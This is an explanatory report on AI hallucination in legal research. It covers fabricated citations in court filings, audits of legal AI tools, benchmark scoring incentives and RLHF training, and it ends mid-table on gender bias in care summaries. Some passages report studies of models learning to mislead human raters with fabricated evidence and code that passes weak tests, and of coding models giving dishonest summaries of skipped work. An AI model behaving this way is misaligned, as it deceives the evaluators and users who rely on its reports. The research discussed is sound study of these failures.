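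After an internal review, Deloitte corrected the references and rewrote the court summary. It maintained that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. Rudge disagreed, arguing in PQ Magazine's *AI errors 'star' in Deloitte report* that nobody could trust recommendations built on a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology".

The released letters confirm that Deloitte used AI for code analysis, citations and one summary, but not that AI wrote the recommendations. The technical findings may rest on the code analysis and need no academic support. But if a recommendation depended on one of the false sources, Deloitte needed other evidence to keep it, and it named none in its letter to the department. The lawyer in *Leiske* similarly removed the quotation marks but kept the claims.

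### How the errors came to light

| Document | Who exposed the errors | Time until then | Evidence that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* brief | The special master | A few hours | Copeland's sworn statement |
| CorMedix opinion | The defendants' lawyers | About three weeks | The judge's letter |
| Mississippi order | The state attorney general's office | Three days at most | The judge's letter |
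| *Shahid* order | The wife, on appeal | Not recorded | The appeal court's suspicion |
| *Payne* order | The Georgia Supreme Court | About six months | The prosecutor's affidavit |
| Deloitte report | An academic in the field | About seven weeks | The firm's own account |

None of the people who exposed these errors had helped to produce the documents. The opposing parties wanted to find faults, Wilner was curious about the cases, and Rudge already knew the literature. This doesn't prove that outsiders are better reviewers, because an error that a colleague catches before filing never becomes public. Outside readers with the means to object are also not always available. Grassley noted in a speech, which the committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, that both federal orders had involved sophisticated parties. He feared that the truth might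 never have come out if the litigants had been poor or had no lawyer.

### Why adding reviewers can weaken checking

If reviewers work independently, each one removes some of the errors that the others missed:

share of errors that survive = (1 − first reviewer's catch rate) × (1 − second reviewer's catch rate) × …

Suppose one careful reviewer catches 60% of errors, so 40% survive. With three such reviewers, only about 6% would survive (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But each may read less closely because they expect the other two to catch the errors. If each then catches only 20%, about 51% survive (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is worse than with one careful reviewer. Psychologists call this loss of effort social loafing. It happens partly because people feel less responsible for a task when others share it, which is known as diffusion of responsibility. Even three diligent reviewers will catch fewer errors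 than this calculation implies if they all make the same check. For example, they might all confirm that a case exists without reading the judgment.

Only *Lacey* has direct evidence that each person expected someone else to check, because Vahedy, Keech and Copeland all swore to it. In the Georgia cases this is an inference. The trial judges may have assumed that the lawyers had verified their own citations, or that the other side would have objected to false ones, but the appeal rulings do not record the judges' reasons. Deloitte's letter describes the review the firm carried out after the errors became public, but not any earlier checks.

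*Lacey* also shows how a handover can hide where a citation came from. Vahedy checked the cases he had found but trusted the ones from Copeland, so he treated a chatbot's research as if a senior lawyer had done it. A note saying that the outline contained unchecked AI research might have led him to check those cases too.

Wilner finally exposed the full extent of the errors by ordering Copeland or Keech to personally review every citation and quotation in the first brief and take responsibility for the result. Copeland, Keech and Vahedy, who by then knew there were errors to find, each checked them all and submitted closely matching lists of what was wrong three days later.

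## The audit of commercial legal research tools

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, also owns CoCounsel, the tool used for the *Farris* brief. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both sell lawyers AI tools that look up real legal documents before answering, and both have advertised this as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that the design cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, said that CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

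The companies published no evidence for these claims. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of the companies' products in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, which also belongs to Thomson Reuters. They did not test CoCounsel. For comparison, they put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no database to consult.

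### How retrieval-augmented generation works and fails

All three products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and a language model writes its answer from them. If someone asks a plain chatbot when a court decided a case, the model has only what it learned in training, which may be very little for an obscure case. A retrieval system finds the case in a database and gives the model the date along with the question.

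A typical system answers a question in several steps, each of which can introduce an error. Software first turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares this embedding with those of the documents in its database and picks the closest matches. It then adds text from those documents to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them.

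The search can fetch the wrong documents, because documents with similar wording can concern different legal issues. One of the audit's questions, from a bar exam course, was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The answer depended on the law of negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI fetched material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

A document can also be on the right subject but no longer be good law. In an answer about searching a driver's car, Lexis+ AI presented the rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as valid and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* had overruled *Arturo D.* A judgment that overrules a case usually discusses it at length, so a search for similar text may well return the overruling judgment without detecting that the two conflict.

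A model can misread a document even when it has the right one. Judges set out each side's arguments before ruling on them, and a model may report an argument as the ruling. Westlaw's tool reported that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, but this was the defendant's argument, which the court had rejected.

The way a tool adds citations can hide errors. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the text, and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If they are right, the false claim stays in the text without the citation that would best help a reader catch it.

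One exchange shows how these failures combine. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool replied with *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia. The search probably retrieved it because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the order, only about 900 words long, used the word "judge" nine times. The model then attributed the order to Wilgarten, although its own summary described an appeal from a decision by a Judge Ellis. Judge Leonie Brinkema actually wrote it. The order was also not notable, since it was unpublished and only one later decision outside the same case had cited it.

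### How the researchers chose questions and marked answers

Magesh and colleagues tested the tools with 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses, and 70 depended on a particular place or time, such as questions about overturned cases. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. The researchers took 40 questions from existing sets and wrote or adapted the rest. They registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not select the ones that made the tools fail.

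They marked each answer for correctness and, if it was correct, for whether its sources supported it. This gave three possible outcomes:

- **Accurate:** the answer is correct and cites valid sources for its main claims.
- **Incomplete:** the tool refuses, gives an irrelevant answer, or answers correctly without citing sources.
- **Hallucinated:** the answer contains a false statement, or is misgrounded.

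An answer can therefore be true and still count as hallucinated. The audit's example is a correct statement that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning.

Three people marked the answers. A fourth, working only from the written criteria, marked a random sample of 48 again and chose the same outcome 85.4% of the time, or for 41 of them. Some matches would happen by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

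kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The markers disagreed on about one answer in seven. Their kappa was 0.77, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. Together, these figures imply that the markers would have agreed on about 37% of answers by chance. Some of the judgments are difficult even for people who know the law and have the sources open.

### What the audit found

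| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three, so retrieval seems to have helped. The last column, calculated from the others, matters more for silent errors because users can easily notice a refusal or a missing citation. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI overall, but it did worse when incomplete answers are excluded. It searches only guides written by the company's own lawyers and often found nothing to use, and almost half of its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded. Magesh and colleagues likewise found that direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy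 than those from GPT-4.

Westlaw's tool may have done worse partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. A single false claim was enough to count an answer as hallucinated. If each claim had a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with 5 claims would have a 14% chance of containing an error, while one with 12 claims would have a 31% chance and would also take longer to check.

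The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the hallucinated answers from Westlaw's tool, often when the search had found useful documents. A better search engine probably wouldn't have prevented most of those errors. The tools handled false premises better than the researchers had feared, and Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected them.

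### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and granted it only after the researchers had released results for the other products. It also published its own error rate, 10%, for the first time, to show that its internal tests had produced very different results. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang et al., 2026), which shares two authors with the audit, responds that the choice of questions may explain the gap. Nobody outside Thomson Reuters can check this, because the company has not disclosed how it built its test.

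Both figures could be right. Suppose a tool gets 33% of hard questions wrong and 5% of routine ones. If 18% of the questions are hard, its overall error rate is about 10%. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions are not a typical sample of what lawyers ask. They made the test hard because lawyers most need research on difficult points, and because they wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the vendors claimed. Even an error rate of 10%, the company's own figure, means that it had not. But a lawyer can't tell from either figure how often the tool will be wrong about her own questions.

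The companies also used the word "hallucination" more narrowly. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis later explained that it was promising real links, "not perfection". Magesh and colleagues answer that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

The audit's rates are out of date, because LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the tests and GPT-4 is several generations old. A report on the legal industry from AI as Normal Technology argues that better models have not yet produced more reliable legal products, because firms need time to change how they work and train their staff. Lawyers would need a new audit of the same products to know how far the rates have fallen.

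### Evidence that AI improves legal work

The audit measured what the tools produced before anyone had checked it, whereas Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, measured the work people produced with such tools. They randomly assigned 127 law students to complete legal tasks with Vincent AI (a legal research tool that uses retrieval), OpenAI's o1-preview (an early reasoning model that works through a problem before answering) or no AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%.

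Vincent AI achieved this without adding hallucinations to the students' work. The researchers found that o1-preview deepened the students' analysis, but they do not credit it with the same result as Vincent AI. The companies behind the tools gave the students free access but did not fund the trial.

These results are compatible with the audit, because the products were different and a student can correct an error before handing in the work. A tool can also improve most of a memo but leave one misdescribed case in it, so a higher average grade does not show that the errors are gone.

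Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) report an even more favourable result in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. Sixteen contract law professors from 14 American law schools, who all used the same casebook, supplied questions like those students ask in office hours. The researchers chose 40, and each professor answered ten, spending no more than about three minutes on each and doing no research. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieved passages from the casebook, answered the same questions at a similar length. The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers and chose the answer in each pair that they would rather give a student.

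The professors preferred the AI answer to the human one about 75% of the time, and every professor preferred the AI answers overall. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers.

### Whether expert preference measures correctness

Salinas and colleagues say that the professors were choosing a preferred answer rather than grading correctness. The two should still be related, since a contracts professor will often notice a mistake in first-year contract law and prefer another answer. Gemini's lead was also slightly larger on questions about the content of cases and statutes, which usually have a right answer, than on hypothetical disputes. Style explained only part of the preference. Longer answers tended to win, but length, structure, tone and similar features together predicted a smaller AI lead than the professors gave.

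The professors also agreed with each other more than a shared preference for AI answers would explain. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a common professional standard. But sixteen professors could share a standard that rewards clear, well-organised answers and still all miss the same error.

The method is particularly poor at detecting silent errors. The professors did not have to look anything up, so a misdescribed case would probably count against an answer only if they remembered the case. They had to choose one answer from each pair, even if both were wrong. They also compared AI with colleagues who wrote quickly from memory, not with a lawyer who had researched the point. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that AI gives good answers on material the professors know well, but it provides little evidence about the obscure authorities that mislead lawyers.

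The result for retrieval was similar. On questions that the casebook could answer, the professors chose NotebookLM over plain Gemini only 42% of the time, even though NotebookLM had the casebook. The researchers suggest that long documents may have distracted the model. It is also possible that sourced answers are useful mainly because people can check them, which these professors did not need to do.

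Salinas and colleagues ranked newer models using another AI model, Llama-4 Maverick, as the judge. Its judgments had matched those of the majority of the professors as often as the most typical professor's had. By its judgments, every AI system beat the professors on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first. This method extends the professors' preferences to more models but still does not measure correctness.

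AI judges can also be too generous. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested GPT-4o as a grader of the exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it scored each of three AI-written answers higher than the human examiners did, at between 85 and 90 points. Its scores barely separated one much weaker answer from the other two. GPT-4o is an older model, and grading an exam differs from choosing between two short answers, so this result doesn't prove that Maverick was wrong, but it is a reason to validate an AI judge on each new task.

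### High-confidence errors in Indian contract law

Tests with an expected answer can reveal errors that preference judgments miss. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), lawyers graded several models' written answers to an Indian bar exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost matched human candidates on ethics and tied with them on leading cases, but did worse on practice and procedure. The graders found that several of the models had failed to cite controlling precedents.

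John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, looked at whether a system's stated confidence could warn the user. In early 2026 they gave three consumer systems 60 short disputes in Indian contract law. Each system had to provide a verdict, its legal basis and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The researchers then calculated a high-confidence error rate:

high-confidence error rate = wrong verdicts with a confidence of 9 or 10 ÷ all verdicts × 100%

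| System | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 46 | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |

All 19 of Meta AI's errors had a confidence score of at least 9, so a user who checked only answers with lower scores would have caught none of them. The same user would have caught three of ChatGPT's seven errors. Models tend to sound certain partly because of how developers train them.

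One of the disputes concerned a buyer who hired someone else to complete a deal after the seller broke the contract, then sued for the cost. Indian law requires at least 30 days' written notice first, and the buyer had given none. Perplexity's answer relied on a seven-day period that does not exist.

John and colleagues prompted each system to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court judge and to give a definitive verdict, which they acknowledge may have raised the confidence scores. They also caution that the rate does not measure calibration, because it leaves out how often a system is right when it is confident. A system that was always wrong with a confidence of 8 would score a perfect 0%. The sample is also small, at 60 disputes, and the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's rate runs from about 3% to 16%, which overlaps with Perplexity's.

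The researchers suspect that the systems favour older judgments over a 2018 change in the law because so many older judgments exist. Each system scored lowest on the ten disputes about that change, but this is weak evidence, because each scored only one dispute higher on the previous ten, which covered damages and contract terms.

### Why independent error rates are scarce

The audit covered three products, and the later studies mostly tested students or general-purpose models. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote both the audit and the benchmarking paper, said in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) that "we know surprisingly little about the performance of legal AI systems". Guha and colleagues argue that this ignorance persists because no single group has all the money, access, expertise and incentive needed to publish good tests.

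Testing legal AI is unusually expensive because people with legal training have to read each answer and its sources, and the right answer can depend on where and when someone asks. A chest X-ray that shows pneumonia in California also shows it in Alabama, but eviction rules can differ between counties and change from year to year.

Vendors have the money and access to audit their own tools, but they profit from a flattering result. The legal AI company Paxton AI announced that its tool had scored over 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". According to Guha and colleagues, the task was to recognise whether one case had explicitly overruled another, which is so easy that programs that only count words get nearly perfect scores.

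Law firms know what lawyers ask in practice, but a firm that finds out which tool works best has little reason to tell its competitors. Magesh and colleagues note that the large American firm Paul Weiss tested Harvey, a legal AI product, but published no results.

Academics are more willing to publish, but often can't access the products or pay enough lawyers to mark the answers. Journals also reward new tests more than repeats, although lawyers need repeats because the products keep changing. Developers may also train their models on published questions, deliberately or not, so the auditors withheld a random half of their data. Public bodies such as bar associations have the clearest duty to inform everyone, but lack the technical staff and funds.

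Guha and colleagues make different proposals for different budgets. A well-funded body could copy the American standards agency NIST, which has tested facial recognition software since 1994 and keeps its test data private so that vendors can't prepare for it. With less money, regulators, academics, law firms and vendors could share the testing, although the law firms might want to see the results first. If there is very little money, funders should pay for small tests of the tools used by people who can't afford a lawyer, because those people are least able to check the answers.

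## Why trained models give wrong answers with confidence

In the test on Indian contract law, Meta AI gave all 19 of its wrong verdicts a confidence score of 9 or 10. The way developers train and grade language models partly explains this. Most tests give a model no credit for answering "I don't know", and much of its training rewards answers that people like, even when those people couldn't check them.

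### Errors from learning to predict text

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by OpenAI staff, proves that this stage leads to false statements even if every sentence in the collection is true.

The proof turns the model into a judge of sentences. A model gives every possible sentence a probability, so anyone can use it as a crude test of truth by accepting the sentences it rates as likely and rejecting the others. If the test faces an equal mix of true and false sentences, then roughly:

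share of the model's output that is false ≥ 2 × share of sentences that the test misjudges

The test works well where the text follows a pattern, as in spelling, but does little better than a coin toss on facts that don't follow one. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

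On this account, a model should do better on a landmark judgment that thousands of documents discuss than on a trial court's order that appears once. But repetition doesn't fully explain the errors. Authors, libraries and later writers all mention a published work, yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

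Later training is supposed to correct these errors, but models often still answer when they don't know. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

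### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

A benchmark, the standard test for AI models, usually gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A wrong answer then scores the same as "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the average score for answering is:

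p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since "I don't know" still scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). The 10% guess now scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points on average. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, so the model should still give it.

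Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential AI tests that feature on popular leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

They also measured what this does to a simple safeguard. Four leading models of late 2025 answered 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. In a second run, each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The published scores imply these shares:

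| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with the check | Wrong with the check | No answer with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check cut wrong answers sharply for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also reduced the number of right answers for every model, so a developer who measures only accuracy would reject it. If scoring subtracts one point for each wrong answer and adds one for each right answer, the check improves all four models' scores.

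Stating the penalty in the question helped, but not enough. When the researchers deducted three or nine times as many points for a wrong answer as they gave for a right one, and told the models so, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The scoring argument is simple and hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much of models' behaviour it explains. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose their data and methods, but they did not compare a model trained on ordinary scoring with one trained on penalties for wrong answers. Their framework also fits a short question better than a legal brief, where a model can be uncertain about one citation among thirty. In a brief, the equivalent of "I don't know" would be to add a note beside that citation or leave it out.

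Searching for documents doesn't remove the incentive either. If a research tool finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still gives more credit for an answer than for an admission that the search failed. For example, Ask Practical Law AI would score poorly on such a test just because it left 62% of the audit's questions without a complete answer.

### Training on human approval

After the first stage of training, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If the raters miss an error, the training can reward it.

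*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models, each with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. People then judged the output from before and after RLHF without being told which was which.

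For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with ratings specific to the task and once with general ratings from a public website where users compare chatbots. These are the shares of wrong answers that people accepted as right:

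| Task and type of rating | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, and people did not put in less effort. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. Wrong answers in the reading task became more consistent and included more convincing fabricated evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the programmers wrote. During training, the programming model only had to pass the two simplest tests for each problem to earn its reward.

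The reading result is now in doubt. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted ratings did not receive the passage at all. The model being trained therefore couldn't learn to answer most of the questions correctly, and the rating model couldn't tell whether its answers were right.

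Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with general ratings, using the full passages, a newer model and prompts for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original result to the missing text, but the newer model or the new prompts may have mattered too. With the original setup, they had reproduced the finding that accuracy fell as the predicted ratings rose. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the ratings rose. They did not test the model and the prompts separately. They also did not repeat the part with human judges, so they have not shown how many wrong answers people would accept from the corrected version.

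Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique. They said many companies shorten texts to save computing power. They also said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the judge, because real raters lack the time to check long sources. They stood by their claim that the effect was unintended. But the original paper did not mention these choices and presented its training as standard practice.

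The experiment is best read as evidence about evaluators who can't see the source. Someone who rates a legal answer without opening the judgments is in much the same position as the evaluator in the reading task. In another run, Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, and the resulting model misled people far less often. The programming result also seems more reliable than the reading result, since the critics found some shortened text in the programming task but would be surprised if it explained most of the effect. It is unknown how often this happens when developers train commercial legal tools, and the models in the experiment are now very old.

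### The claim that fabrication has a calculable tipping point

Neil Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University, has proposed a different cause, inside the model itself. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), including Johnson, apply his theory to legal drafting in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*. They argue that fabrication is partly deterministic, meaning that a model's output flips from sound law to invented cases when its internal state crosses a calculable threshold. Johnson and Huo (2025) presented the theory earlier in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*.

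The legal paper models attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier words when choosing the next one. It reduces the model to one attention unit and the vocabulary to four kinds of content, each with coordinates that the researchers picked. Correct law is (0.8, 0) and legal falsehood is (0.9, 0.5). At each step, the unit takes a weighted average of everything so far, then produces the kind of content that best matches that average, measured by multiplying corresponding coordinates and adding the results.

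The worked example imitates the request behind *Mata v. Avianca*, using two neutral facts and two items about an unsettled legal question. The unit repeats neutral facts twice and then produces correct law six times. After that, a false output scores highest, by 0.477 to 0.472.

The chosen coordinates guarantee this outcome. Correct law matches falsehood (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) better than it matches itself (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), so each correct passage brings the model closer to fabrication. If neutral facts replace the two unsettled items, the fabrication appears sooner, after four correct passages instead of six. This contradicts Restrepo and colleagues' claim that the unsettled question is the main destabilising element. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, use the same coordinates to illustrate content that delays tipping. Models may well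 be less reliable on unsettled law, where the training text is thin, but this calculation is not evidence of that.

The theory has some support from real models. Johnson and Huo tested it on six small models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters, using everyday prompts such as questions about the shape of the Earth. The formula gave the right result in 16 of 18 cases, only three more than a rule that always predicted an immediate flip. Both failures involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which resembles the false claim if one compares only the words.

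Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extended the tests to seven models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They correctly predicted whether the flip would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases, but they acknowledge that the theory does not cover every way a model can fail. Outsiders can't inspect the internal values of commercial models, so for those models the 2026 papers show only that patterns in ChatGPT's published output resemble what the theory describes.

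These tests show that the internal geometry of some small models helps predict when they will switch to undesirable text, but none of the tests predicted where a model would invent a case in a brief. Restrepo and colleagues are right to warn lawyers not to trust a whole draft just because its opening paragraphs are accurate, though that advice doesn't require a formula. Their legal conclusion doesn't require one either, as they acknowledge, because lawyers are already responsible for whatever they file.

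### What developers do about it

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published standard for how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Ordinary benchmarks score a wrong answer the same as no answer, so a model can lose marks for following the standard. The ranking also doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that the right threshold depends on the use, because a wrong figure for a lift's maximum load is worse than a wrong acronym.

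According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of one of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that developers issue with new models), Anthropic's standard also covers omissions and technically true statements that mislead. The standard also rules out vague, heavily hedged answers given to avoid controversy, so a model can't meet it by qualifying every sentence. A memo that omits a controlling case could violate the standard by creating a false impression, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

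Developers also try to make models report their own shortcuts. A coding model may skip part of a task and then describe the work as finished, leaving the user no sign that anything is missing. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic found dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases with Claude Fable 5, compared with 65.2% with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. This large improvement in coding summaries doesn't establish that a model used for legal work would disclose that it had cited a judgment without opening it.

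Progress on abstention is uneven. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that hallucination had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. But according to its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without reference material, and so gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1's score after subtracting wrong answers was slightly lower. It also more often followed instructions to assert something false when it judged the harm to be low.

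Figures from spring 2026 show that models from different companies differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer when they lack the right one. Live in the Future, a technology site, reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate counts wrong answers only among the questions a model failed to get right, so GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions and withheld an answer on about 6%. The hallucination rate was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, which usually withheld an answer when it did not have the right one.

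How often a model abstains also depends on the question. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species of microbe and could reply "NA". The models made up a classification in 33.6% of replies, with rates for individual models from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5 handled 97.5% of the invented names correctly, but on SimpleQA it gave wrong answers to 44% of questions and declined only 7%. A lawyer's question about an obscure but genuine case is probably more like SimpleQA than the microbe test, because the case exists and the question usually doesn't offer an "NA" option.

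### Why the remaining errors can be harder to see

Developers can most easily remove the errors that their raters and tests detect. Other errors may remain after training because they are hard to notice, which is also why a lawyer may later miss them. Automated graders miss errors too. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as judges sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as right, even in mathematics.

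Suppose a model makes 60 errors that are easy to spot, such as invented cases, and 40 that are hard to spot, such as misdescribed holdings. New training removes 90% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones, leaving 6 and 30. If reviewers catch 90% of easy errors and 25% of hard ones, the result is:

| | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that survive | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 100 | 64 | 36 | 64% |
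| After the new training | 36 | about 13 | about 23 | 36% |

The model makes 64% fewer errors, but finished work contains only 36% fewer, even though the reviewers are as skilled as before. In practice, they may also relax as the tool improves and catch an even smaller share of the errors.

A lawyer who reads "I could not find authority for this" knows what to look up, but abstention doesn't mark the errors in the answers that remain. In the SimpleQA experiment, the models that compared two of their own answers still got between 9% and 20% of all questions wrong. In those cases the model had classified its two answers as consistent even though the first was wrong, so a lawyer who checks a doubtful answer by asking the same chatbot again may well get the same mistake.

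## Gender bias in summaries of care records

Some of the clearest evidence of hidden bias comes from social care in England. Lepone (2025) reports that more than half of local authorities there use language models in social work. Paperwork takes up much of a social worker's time, and a client's record can go back decades, so councils have good reason to want software that summarizes the notes. But managers also rely on these records to decide how quickly to act on a case.

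In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested whether language models' summaries of care records change with the client's gender. The test used real records that a London local authority kept between 2010 and 2020.

### Swapping the gender in real records

Rickman took the passages in which social workers described the needs of 3,046 older people. He kept passages of 200 to 500 words and removed duplicates, along with any that would not describe a comparable situation if the gender were changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. Llama 3, a model from Meta, then rewrote each passage about a woman as one about a man, and vice versa. Rickman discarded pairs that differed in the number of sentences or in the number of words per sentence, apart from gendered words. This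 left 617 pairs.

The method is a counterfactual test. A model passes if, for every possible output:

P(output | the record as written) = P(output | the same record with the gender changed)

The condition concerns probabilities because a model can write a different summary each time it runs, even from identical text. One pair of differing summaries is therefore weak evidence of bias, so a tester needs to compare many pairs.

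Four models summarised both versions of each record: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019. Each model wrote summaries at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. Rickman scored how positive or negative the language was, counted words on themes such as physical health, and looked for individual words that appeared more often for one gender. He also checked his measuring tools and dropped one sentiment-scoring program because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original notes.

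### Results for the four models

The original notes used each health term equally often for both genders, so a consistent gap in the summaries has to come from the model.

| Model | Physical-health words, women | Physical-health words, men | Mental-health words, women | Mental-health words, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
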